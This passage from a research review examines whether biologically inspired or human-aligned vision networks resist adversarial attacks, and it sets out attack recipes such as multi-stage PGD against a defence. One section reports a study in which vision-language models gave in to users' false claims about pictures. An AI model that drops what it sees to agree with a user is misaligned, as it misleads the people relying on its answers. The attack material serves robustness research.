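2. Half the filters feed "simple cells", which respond only when the light and dark bars fall in the right places. The other half feed "complex cells", which respond to the stripes wherever the bars fall.
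3. Each cell's response gets random noise with a variance equal to the response, because a real neuron shown the same picture twice does not respond identically.

The rest of the network then learns from ImageNet photographs in the usual way. The table compares a VOneNet built from ResNet50, a standard image network, with three alternatives.

| Network | Unaltered pictures | White-box attacks | Blur, noise, weather and similar damage |
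|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet50 with the V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| ResNet50, trained on noisy and restyled pictures | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |

On these figures, the V1 front end protected against attacks nearly as well as adversarial training did, reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures much less, and needed no adversarial examples.

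Randomness inside a defence often masks gradients, so Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradients over ten runs at each step of PGD. They also confirmed that more steps made the attack stronger and that large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to 0%.

The noise mattered more than any other part of the front end. A version trained and tested without it lost 30.6 points of white-box accuracy, falling to about 20%, not far above the ordinary network. But when the noise was present in training and switched off only for the attack, the network kept more than half of its gain. The attacker faced no randomness in that test, so training with noise must have taught the later layers something useful. Noise alone was not enough, since adding it to the first block of an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of the full improvement on a combined score for attacks and damaged pictures.

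The biological details mattered less. When Dapello and colleagues drew the filter settings evenly from the biological range, instead of following the distributions measured in primates, white-box accuracy changed by 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Versions with and without noise also predicted the monkeys' neurons about equally well, although one was far more robust. They conclude that researchers still need to work out when and why matching biology helps.

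The near-tie with adversarial training depends on how they calculated the scores. Each white-box figure is an average over three ways of measuring the size of a change, with two budgets for each. When they capped the change to each pixel value, the budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255. An ordinary image file records 256 levels of brightness, so 1/1020 is a quarter of the smallest change it can store. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2021) separated the results by budget in *Bio-inspired Robustness*, a review of seven such defences. At 1/1020 the V1 network was 1.1 points ahead of the adversarially trained one. It was 25 points behind at 1/255 and 33.6 points behind at 4/255, a common budget for ImageNet.

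Machiraju and colleagues add that the comparison was also unfair to adversarial training because the comparison network was trained against changes of 4/255, but the main test used much smaller ones. Training it against changes of the sizes used in the test would have been fairer.

This conclusion comes from a closer reading of existing results, not a stronger attack, and the defence is still a real improvement over an undefended network. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), a later work on the design, adds earlier stages of the visual system to the front end and concentrates on common image corruptions rather than attacks. Its V1 block omits the noise, the component that contributed most to robustness against attacks.

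### Ensemble everything everywhere

Of the four defences, the network that Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented in 2024 came with the boldest claim and was attacked most thoroughly. It is based on the eye's constant jitter, which shifts the image on the retina by at least the width of the finest detail the eye can resolve. The jitter is usually explained as a way to stop the image from fading, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect that it also makes vision more robust.

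To imitate this, they copy each 32 × 32 picture at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. They add noise to each copy, shift it by up to three pixels, change its contrast and colour slightly, and enlarge it back to full size. The network receives all four copies at once, stacked like extra colour channels.

The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers often still respond as they would to a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore trained a small classifier on each of many layers and combined the classifiers' predictions by vote.

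Averaging the layers' scores would be risky, because an attacker could push one layer to an extreme score and swing the result. Their alternative, CrossMax, borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid cannot set the price. CrossMax works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the layer's highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class gets 0.
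2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest score across the layers. The class with the best result wins.

Here is an invented example with four layers and three classes. The picture shows a cat, and an attacker has fooled only layer 4.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cat after steps 1 and 2 | Dog after steps 1 and 2 | Truck after steps 1 and 2 |
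|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 20 | −18 | −18 | 0 |
| Result | 4.25 (average) | 2.25 (average) | 5.75 (average) | 0 (third-highest) | −3 (third-highest) | −4 (third-highest) |

The average picks "truck" because of a single score of 20. CrossMax picks "cat", and would still pick it if the attacker raised that score to 2,000.

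The same rule makes the slopes hard to follow. The truck result of −4 comes from layer 1. If the attacker raises layer 1's score by 2, it overtakes layer 2, whose −3 becomes the new result. Raising layer 1's score further then has no effect on the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan count this as a strength, since the attacker has to keep switching layers, but the switching can also mask gradients.

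Without any adversarial training, the network had a reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, measured with AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points better than the best existing defence. Light adversarial training raised the two figures to about 78% and 51%. The network's gradients also looked meaningful, because following them from scratch towards a class produced a picture that people could recognise as that class.

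### How the critics attacked it

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the first version of their November rebuttal, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) agreed that the defence looked unusually promising. It was accurate on unaltered pictures and took little compute to train or run. Its meaningful gradients also suggested that attacks could use them to get through it.

They first ran a diagnostic test that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed in 2022. The tester replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack on the modified network. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the one from the original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time, so it was missing adversarial examples known to exist.

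Zhang and colleagues also plotted how the loss changed around a picture and found sharp spikes. Switching off the randomness made the loss much smoother, and averaging over many runs revealed a stable overall shape with small spikes left on it. This probably explains how the gradients could look meaningful while hiding adversarial examples. A search that starts from a blank picture travels a long way and follows the overall shape, whereas the spikes obstruct an attack limited to 8/255.

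Their attack combined existing techniques:

1. Run PGD for 500 steps. The extra steps partly cancel out the randomness.
2. Replace CrossMax with a plain average, attack that version, and try the resulting pictures on the real defence. The two versions share all their weights, so pictures that fool one often fool the other.
3. Average the slopes over several runs at each step, to deal with the added noise and shifts.
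4. Put CrossMax back and take a few more steps from the pictures found so far. The slopes are still poor, but the attack now starts close to a wrong answer.
5. Repeat the last stage several times, since a picture may have survived by a lucky random draw.

The table shows accuracy after each addition, as the first version reported it. The figures come from 100 test pictures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
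|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attacking the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Finishing on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeating the finish | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the public code, which gave an AutoAttack score of 62% on CIFAR-10. The higher figures, including 72%, came from larger models trained for longer, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released.

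### The bug in the attack

The last row of the table was wrong. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes how he found the error. He wrote his own version of the attack, tracked the size of every change, and could not reproduce the published results. He then read the critics' code and found that each round of the attack kept the picture within 8/255 of its starting point, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture.

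The changes therefore accumulated, reaching 8/255 after one round in Fort's replication, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. The default setting of 20 rounds allows up to 160/255. The critics estimated that the changes were ten times the limit, and Fort reproduces one of their altered pictures that had changed by 83/255, enough for anyone to see. Jie Zhang agreed with the diagnosis by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later.

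One extra line of code would have caught the mistake by comparing each finished picture with the original and rejecting it if any value had changed by more than the budget. Robust accuracy is an upper bound only if the attack stays within the threat model, so an attacker has to show that it does. Most checks in the literature are designed to detect attacks that are too weak. An attack that violates the threat model passes them easily, and the near-zero accuracy it produces looks like success. Publishing the altered pictures alongside the code would let defenders check for themselves.

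In the corrected version, robust accuracy falls from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The new title is more neutral, and the author list now includes Christian Schlarmann, who had independently posted a similar attack with Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. Both versions conclude that masked gradients had inflated the AutoAttack scores, which did not depend on the bug. Fort says the error was in the code that repeats the attack, so it should not have affected the single-round stages, which had already reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 27.5%.

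However, the first version's claim of almost no robustness is too strong. The 14% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is less than a third of the original figure, but an ordinary network scores about zero under this kind of attack, and random guessing among a hundred classes would score 1%.

Fort puts the remaining robustness higher. The critics had attacked a demonstration model, so he attacked a stronger one that used all 54 layers of its network and measured more than 20% robustness on CIFAR-100, a figure he calls preliminary. That is still about half of the roughly 43% that the best adversarially trained networks had achieved by then, according to the comparison in the original paper.

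He also argues that some successful attacks should not count against the defence because they change people's answers too. At a lecture, he showed the audience two pictures that had fooled the network within the proper budget, and a short list of possible labels. The audience mostly agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. But two selected pictures and a restricted choice of labels can't show how often this happens, and it would have to happen very often to offset a fall from 48% to 14%.

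Zhang and colleagues ended by saying that the multi-resolution idea has other uses. It helps to visualise what a classifier has learned, and it can turn classifiers and CLIP into controllable image generators. It also helps attackers, as when Fort and Lakshminarayanan used it to make altered pictures that fool large commercial models such as GPT-4.

### The developmental visual diet

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitate how people learn to see. Newborns see a blurred picture with little contrast and almost no colour, and sharpness, contrast and colour each improve at a different rate over the years. Networks normally train on sharp, full-colour photographs from the start. Lu and colleagues instead used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to degrade the training pictures, heavily at first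 and then less and less. In their main version, one pass through the training pictures represents two months of life, so 150 passes cover the 25 years.

They make three changes to each picture:

- **Sharpness.** They blur the picture with a Gaussian filter of width 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x), where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is the viewer's acuity as a fraction. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the filter is about 9 pixels wide at 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels wide at normal adult vision.
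- **Contrast.** They split the picture into waves of different widths, delete every wave weaker than a threshold, and put the rest back together. The threshold falls with age.
- **Colour.** They mix a grey version with the colour version, (1 − S) · grey + S · colour, and raise S from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when a picture's shape and texture conflict. Adults score about 0.96. A ResNet50 trained normally on 1.5 million pictures scored 0.34, and the version tuned most strongly for shape scored 0.90. A version tuned for accuracy scored 0.70 and named objects in unaltered photographs slightly more accurately than the normally trained network (65.03% against 62.99%).

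Contrast accounted for most of the shape bias. On its own it gave a shape bias of 0.73, whereas blur alone, which earlier studies had emphasised, gave only 0.41.

The adversarial results are also positive, but the tests were much easier than the ones that broke the other defences. At the strongest level tested, accuracy rose from 17% to 40% against the fast gradient sign method, from 13% to 32% against a close relative of it, and from 11% to 39% against PGD. The paper also reports gains against three "black-box attacks": Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise. Random noise is not chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses, so these results show tolerance of damaged pictures more than resistance to an attacker. Lu and colleagues do not describe any tests with AutoAttack or with an attack designed around their method.

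An attack designed around the method may matter less here than it did for the other three defences. The visual diet changes only the training pictures, so the finished network is an ordinary ResNet50 with no added noise, unusual voting rule or processing of the test picture. It therefore has few parts that could make its gradients useless to an attacker. But the saturated networks of 2017 also had ordinary components, and training alone had made their gradients useless. AutoAttack includes a search that needs no gradients, so running it would be an easy way to rule out the same problem here.

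Lu and colleagues compared the diet with adversarial training at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. They acknowledge that the adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks, and base their case for the diet on other results. Their network was about twice as accurate under the strongest impulse noise, took 4.62 times less computing time to train, and relied far more on shape. They call the diet "a competitive alternative" to adversarial training. That is fair for a system that has to cope with fog, blur and cheap cameras, but the evidence doesn't yet support it for a system facing a determined attacker.

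It is also unclear whether relying on shape made the network harder to fool. The contrast step deletes faint patterns from the early training pictures, and Ilyas and colleagues believe attackers exploit such patterns. The network might have become more robust by learning less from them, with shape bias as a side effect. One row of the table for VOneNet supports this explanation. The network trained on noisy and restyled pictures scored 17.3% against attackers, compared with 16.4% for the ordinary network, even though training on photographs with altered textures also raises shape bias.

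### Did the ideas fail, or only the implementations?

Most of the defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke had nothing to do with biology, so the failure of a few biologically inspired ones is weak evidence against modelling defences on human vision. But the methods that survived, adversarial training and certified defences, did not come from the study of vision.

The components that failed also had little to do with vision. Saturation stood in for dendrites but left out their main feature, and CrossMax came from auction theory. This supports the view that the ideas have not yet been properly tested. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with an average and kept the jittered, multi-resolution input, which was the part that imitated the eye, attacks succeeded reliably.

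Fort's essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* argues for continuing to develop such defences. He regards adversarial training as patching because it finds and corrects mistakes one at a time, and he expects it to fail for larger pictures and more classes, where there are too many mistakes to list. He believes that people see in a fundamentally different way, and that no small change to a picture of a cat would make a person see a rocket. The critics also grant that returning to failed ideas can pay off. Adversarial training succeeded only after researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed it.

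The wider record is discouraging so far. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which itself proposes such a defence, says that biologically inspired methods beat unmodified networks but remain far behind the alternatives. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) covers defences based on feedback connections, sleep and the way the brain combines views over time. Researchers had not tested some of these against attacks, and the rest had shown only marginal gains.

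Machiraju and colleagues are more positive. They conclude that feedback and noise clearly help, but say that differences in datasets, budgets and attacks make it very hard to judge any single component. The most complete imitation in their review, by Kim and colleagues, modelled the visual system from the retina through several areas of the cortex. It was the only one of the seven whose designers had not made adversarial examples against their own model. Feedback loops can mask gradients, so good scores against standard attacks deserve extra suspicion.

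If every failure is blamed on the implementation, the theory can't be refuted. Designers can avoid this by replacing the biological part with a plain substitute and attacking both versions. Dapello and colleagues did so and found that filter settings measured in primates gave no advantage over settings drawn uniformly. Lu and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling the order of the developmental stages. Shuffling weakened shape bias, which suggests that the human order matters for how the network learns to see. They did not report the same comparison for attacks, so it remains unclear whether the human order makes a network harder to fool.

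## Are models that see more like people harder to fool?

Each defence in the previous section copied one part of human vision, so its success or failure was evidence only about that design. A wider question is whether models that see more like people are harder to fool, however they came to see that way. Adversarial training might also teach a network to see more like a person, as a side effect. A correlation between human alignment and robustness would fit either claim, so the two need separate experiments.

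### Comparing 144 models

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the correlation on a large scale. They used Brain-Score, a public library that compares vision models with brain recordings and human behaviour. They excluded models that did not suit ImageNet or that their attacks could not handle, then scored the remaining 144 on 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal responses with recordings from the visual cortex. Others test whether it makes the same choices and mistakes as people, and the rest mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, damaged or unusual pictures. Hoak and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on every model.

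The average scores predicted very little. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average accounts for.

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on recognition tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, the best predictor of robustness was performance, which has little to do with resembling people. At the largest, none of the three relationships was statistically significant. The largest budget was only a quarter of the 4/255 that researchers usually allow on ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues kept the budgets small so that the models' scores would spread out instead of all falling to zero.

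Some individual benchmarks correlated better with robustness. Among the neural benchmarks, the one with the highest correlation at the larger budgets tests how well a model matches the responses of V2, the second stage of the visual cortex, to natural textures. Benchmarks that reward relying on shape over texture when the two conflict also kept a positive correlation. However, many of the behavioural benchmarks and many of those based on human brain scans had negative correlations at the medium and large budgets.

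Hoak and colleagues call the best of these predictors strong, but the scale on their chart of correlations runs only from −0.4 to 0.4. A rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation in ranking. Still, if the 144 models were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.3, even with 105 benchmarks to choose from.

The bigger difficulty is that the 144 models include some trained adversarially and some trained to rely on shape. Adversarial training could change how a network handles texture and also make it robust, without either effect causing the other. Hoak and colleagues found that the robust models sit close together when plotted by their benchmark scores, and conclude that specific kinds of alignment lead to robustness. A simpler explanation is that those models share a training method. Repeating the analysis without the adversarially trained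 models would help distinguish between these explanations.

They also left out all seven VOneNets, the networks with a simulated V1 front end, because altered or masked gradients stopped AutoAttack from working on them. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated these networks' robustness. That is possible, but an attack that won't run is not evidence either way, and VOneNet's designers had at least averaged over its noise.

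### Training networks on brain recordings

Comparing existing models can't show the effect of making a network more human-like. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) tried doing so in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They recorded from six macaques' inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system whose activity predicts very accurately which objects a primate will recognise. They then adjusted a whole network so that its late layers responded to pictures more as IT did, while keeping its accuracy.

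Networks that more closely matched inferior temporal (IT) cortex recordings from animals not used in training also made choices more like people's and were more robust. These gains extended to images with different statistics, but not to types of object missing from the IT recordings. A general improvement in how the networks see should have extended to those objects too.

The brain data themselves may not matter, because forcing a network to satisfy an extra condition during training can make it more robust whatever the condition is. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, point out that earlier studies matching networks to V1 recordings got comparable gains from random noise with similar statistics. In their own experiments, they matched a small network to macaque V1, V4 (an intermediate stage) and IT at once, using three training losses. Randomising the brain data made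 a large difference with one loss, a small difference with another and none with the third. They tested on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures rather than attacks, but tests on attacks need the same kind of control.

The best-controlled results come from human brain scans. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) trained a separate network to match each of several successive areas of the human visual system, using scans of people looking at natural scenes. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared these networks with controls. Guidance from later areas gave more robustness than guidance from V1. The guided networks were also more robust than networks guided by random signals or by real brain responses to the wrong pictures, so the content of the brain data seems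 to matter.

It is less clear how much seeing like people helps. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used electrical recordings from the human scalp and found small but consistent improvements.

### A correlation of 0.98 that misled

Shao and colleagues asked what the guided networks had learned. One possibility was that they had learned to use detail of a particular size. Any picture is a sum of light and dark waves, from broad ones that give the overall layout to fine ones that give the texture. People recognise objects mainly from a narrow middle band, which in these pictures is 28 to 56 waves across the image.

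Shao and colleagues tested which bands a network used by attacking it and measuring how much of the perturbation fell in each band. Because the perturbation is limited in size, most of it should fall where the network is most sensitive. Across the guided and control networks, the share in the human band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness, and the share in the broadest waves had one of 0.87.

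They then trained new networks to rely on the human band directly. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled everything outside the band so that only the band held useful information. The networks came to rely more on the human band, but they became easier to fool than ordinary networks, and more scrambling made them even easier to fool. Training networks to rely on the broad waves made them slightly harder to fool, although it changed their use of those waves far more than guidance by brain data had.

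The experiment makes the human band a poor explanation of why the guided networks are robust. It doesn't prove that the band is useless, because scrambling pictures may do other harm. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Someone relying on the correlation alone would have recommended a training method that makes networks weaker.

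### Harmonised networks

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) propose in *Adversarial Alignment* that fooling a robust model should require a large change to the image, and that the change should fall on the parts people use to recognize the object. If an attacker can make a network miss a monkey only by heavily altering the monkey's face, people would probably notice the change and might even be fooled themselves.

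They measured the size and location of the changes needed to fool 283 networks. They measured size by finding the smallest change (in Euclidean length) that flipped the label. To measure location, they compared the change with maps from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the parts of each picture that mattered for recognising it, such as animals' faces and cars' wheels. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to need larger changes (a rank correlation of 0.70), but those changes matched the maps less closely (−0.53). The most accurate network, at 89.57%, scored −0.15 for this match, so attacks on it tended to avoid the parts people use. An older design with 78.98% accuracy scored 0.38.

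To get both properties at once, Linsley and colleagues used a training method called the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L(x, y) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ².

Here g is a map of how strongly each part of the picture affects the network's answer, computed from its gradients, and φ is the map that people made. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to one of several sizes, z puts it on a standard scale, and the plus sign drops negative values. The penalty is small when the network and people rely on the same regions. The last term only keeps the weights θ small.

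Attacks on the harmonised networks fell more on the regions people use than attacks on any other network did. Harmonised networks also resisted larger changes. Flipping a harmonised ResNet50's label took an average change of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

The result about location follows partly from the training, which makes the network's gradients resemble the human maps. A gradient attack follows those gradients, so it should resemble the maps too. The resemblance also carries over to new pictures, which is still useful to know. Linsley and colleagues did not show the altered pictures to anyone, so their study can't show whether the resemblance helps people notice an attack.

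The result about size depends on an attack of only three PGD steps, which masked gradients could easily defeat. This is especially worrying because the method trains the gradients directly. Linsley and colleagues also found a similar pattern with a much stronger attack, in what they call a very small-scale experiment. Even by their own figures, adversarial training gave more protection.

### Resisting words instead of pixels

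*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attacker makes a false claim about a picture without changing it, such as that a photograph of a dog contains no dog. If the model disagrees, the attacker pushes harder. Giving in is a form of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts.

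Shah and colleagues tested each of 12 models on 6,400 such prompts. They also measured how well each model's image-processing part predicted brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Models that better matched the early visual cortex were fooled less often, with a correlation of −0.441. Shah and colleagues argue that representing edges and positions accurately helps keep a model's answers consistent with what is in the picture.

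With only 12 models, the evidence is thin. A permutation test, which shuffles the scores to see how often chance gives a result as strong, gave p = 0.071, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The strongest result concerned claims that a visible object was absent (a correlation of −0.597, p = 0.040). But Shah and colleagues tested 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim, so one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance, and this result is not significant after they correct for that. They also stress that the correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out, but those 12 calculations share nearly all their data, so they provide much less evidence than 12 independent results would.

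The individual models fit the theory poorly. Qwen2-VL-2B matched early visual cortex best but gave in 73.1% of the time. Two versions of SmolVLM with the same type of image processor and fairly similar brain scores gave in 3.7% and 98.6% of the time. Three models agreed with exactly 80.7% of the first claims, which seems to reflect a habit of agreeing with certain wordings, or a quirk in how the software read the answers, more than a judgement about the pictures. The brain scores cover only the visual half of these models, and the language half may well matter more. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational and suggest training a model to match early visual cortex more closely to see whether it gives in less.

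### Perceptually aligned gradients

The first sign that robustness might bring models closer to human perception came from their gradients. Researchers can repeatedly change a picture of a dog in whatever direction raises a network's score for "cat", without keeping the total change small. With an ordinary network, the score rises sharply while the picture gains only faint static, whereas with an adversarially trained network, the dog begins to develop cat-like features. Tsipras and colleagues drew attention to this property, called perceptually aligned gradients, in 2019.

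A linear classifier gives a simple reason to expect it. Let the score be Σ wᵢxᵢ, with y = +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and measure each pixel value xᵢ from the midpoint between the two classes. An attacker with budget ε can lower the margin y · Σ wᵢxᵢ by as much as ε · Σ |wᵢ|. A simplified form of adversarial training therefore makes the average of

y · Σ wᵢxᵢ − ε · Σ |wᵢ|

as large as possible. A weight on pixel i pays for itself only if the average of y · xᵢ is larger than ε in size. With a budget of 8/255, suppose a pixel value is on average 5/255 above the midpoint for dogs and 5/255 below it for cats. Ordinary training would use that difference, but adversarial training sets the weight to zero. The gradient of a linear score is just its list of weights, so after adversarial training the gradient contains only the larger differences, which people have a better chance of seeing.

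Deep networks are more complicated, but the same pressure applies. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks use patterns too faint for people to see. Consistent with this, when Salvatore and colleagues used networks to generate pictures from noise, only the most robust networks produced any that people could recognise.

Aligned gradients don't prove that a model is robust, though. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution network also had them, but stronger attacks cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%.

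### Do robust models match the brain?

Several studies have found that robust networks share sensitivities with people and monkeys. Researchers have used them to design changes that alter what people see, for example, which ordinary networks do less well. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, searched for small changes to pictures that would disturb individual recording sites in monkey IT. As the title suggests, the sites turned out to be no more resistant than the units of adversarially trained networks. (A single site is not a whole monkey, which can combine many of them.)

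The comparisons with brain recordings are mixed:

- *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that adversarially trained networks predict the activity of macaque V1 better than ordinary ones do.
- *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared several measures of how well networks cope with unfamiliar pictures. Only resistance to attack predicted how well a network matched brain responses to naturalistic images.
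- *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that a robust version of CLIP makes it easier to work out from a brain scan which picture a person was looking at.
- *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine robust networks from RobustBench against macaque V4 and IT and found no improvement over ordinary ones. The robust networks had become less like ordinary networks without becoming more like the brain.

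These results may conflict less than they seem to. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that close to a given picture, where adversarial training applies, robust networks capture the brain's sensitivities better than standard networks do. The study of nine networks tested whether this local resemblance spreads to the representation as a whole, and in its data it did not.

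### Pictures that split two robust classifiers

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test of whether robust models judge pictures as people do. The test used controversial stimuli, which are pictures made so that two models confidently disagree about them. At least one model must then be wrong by human standards, and asking people shows which.

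Tal Golan, one of the team, had tried this in 2020 with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. When a robust model disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the robust model. But when two robust models disagreed, the search often produced pictures that people could not recognise. A classifier must always choose a class, so a strange answer to a meaningless picture is only weak evidence against it.

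Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures from BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images from a list of numbers. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers of different designs, with 42.2% to 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. To make one picture:

1. Choose two classifiers and give each a different target class, say "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
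2. Generate 22 candidate pictures. Each comes from 130 numbers: 128 that control its appearance and two that control the mixture of lion and race car.
3. Score each candidate with −log f₁(lion) − log f₂(race car), where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities the two classifiers give to their targets. Lower is better.
4. Shift the search towards the candidates with the best scores, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

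The score is low only when both classifiers are confident in their targets. It is 0.21 if each gives its target a probability of 0.9, but 2.31 if one gives 0.99 and the other 0.1. The search uses no gradients, so masked gradients can't interfere with it.

Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs of targets, and four classifiers give six pairs of models. Reznik and colleagues ran the search eight times for each combination, plus a few extra runs where it had failed, and kept the three best pictures from each, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

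Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, so every picture got ten judgements. They chose between the two target labels and said each time whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels came from two competing models.

| Classifier | Agreement with people, on pictures made to split it from another model |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
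| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The four classifiers agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even when all ten participants chose the same label, so ambiguous pictures did not cause the low agreement. On judgements that people marked as certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%. The two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, slightly resembled people on a measure that also accounts for confidence, but far less than people resembled each other.

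### Did the design force the result?

A score of about 50% looks suspicious, because the two models always give opposite labels. Whichever label a participant picks will match exactly one of them, so their two rates must add up to 100%. The average over all four classifiers would therefore have been about 50% whatever labels people picked.

The individual scores could still vary, however, as Reznik and colleagues showed by simulating participants whose preferences matched one of the classifiers, with realistic inconsistency added. That classifier agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and the other three would have had to average about 38%. Real people favoured none of the four, so no classifier stood out as more human-like than the others. This is a weaker finding than four separate scores at chance would suggest.

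The search selected only pictures on which the classifiers disagreed, so the result doesn't mean that they misjudge half of all pictures either. Two excellent models that each made a few mistakes would also split people's votes about evenly on pictures chosen this way.

The results for models outside the search are easier to interpret because nothing in the design fixed their scores. Reznik and colleagues showed the same pictures to 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench. On average, these models agreed with a given participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Pairs of the models agreed only 67.2% of the time, so people share a way of sorting these pictures that the models don't share with people or with one another. The gap of 14 points is a better estimate of the general mismatch between models and people than the scores near 50%,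 though it too comes from pictures selected to be difficult for robust models.

Among the 17 models, the more robust ones agreed with people no more than the less robust ones did, which is a reason to doubt that moving up the leaderboard will bring human-like judgement. But all 17 were already fairly robust, and Reznik and colleagues did not test an ordinary network on these pictures. Their results show that adversarial training does not take a network all the way to human judgement, but it may still bring a network closer, as Golan's earlier experiment suggests.

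Reznik and colleagues set out further limits. All the models came from work on one threat model, in which each pixel value can change by up to 4/255, so other kinds of robustness might give other results. They used existing models that differed in many ways at once, and had only one trained copy of each, so they do not attribute any difference between models to design. Individual people might also have their own blind spots, which a search aimed at one person's brain would uncover. Such a search is hard to run, so the 17 untargeted models are the fairer comparison with people.

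Their explanation is that adversarial training controls what a network does only within a small distance of natural photographs. The generated pictures lie further away, where the training doesn't determine the boundary between "lion" and "race car". They suggest training classifiers to model what the members of each class look like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. Such classifiers matched people better on small pictures, but nobody has shown whether they would in a test like this one at ImageNet's scale.

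### What each kind of evidence can show

Correlations across many models can help identify possible causes of robustness, such as how a network handles texture. The experiment on frequency bands shows why researchers then need to change that property and attack the resulting model. Researchers have done this with brain recordings, and the gains over shuffled data are reasonable evidence that human-like representations can cause some robustness. It is still uncertain how much of the gain would remain after a determined adaptive attack.

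Targeted disagreement tests the other direction. As with robust accuracy, a model's agreement with people on the pictures found so far is an upper bound on its agreement on the worst pictures, because a better search can only find worse ones. The method can refute a claim that a model sees as people do, but a model may pass only because the search was poor.

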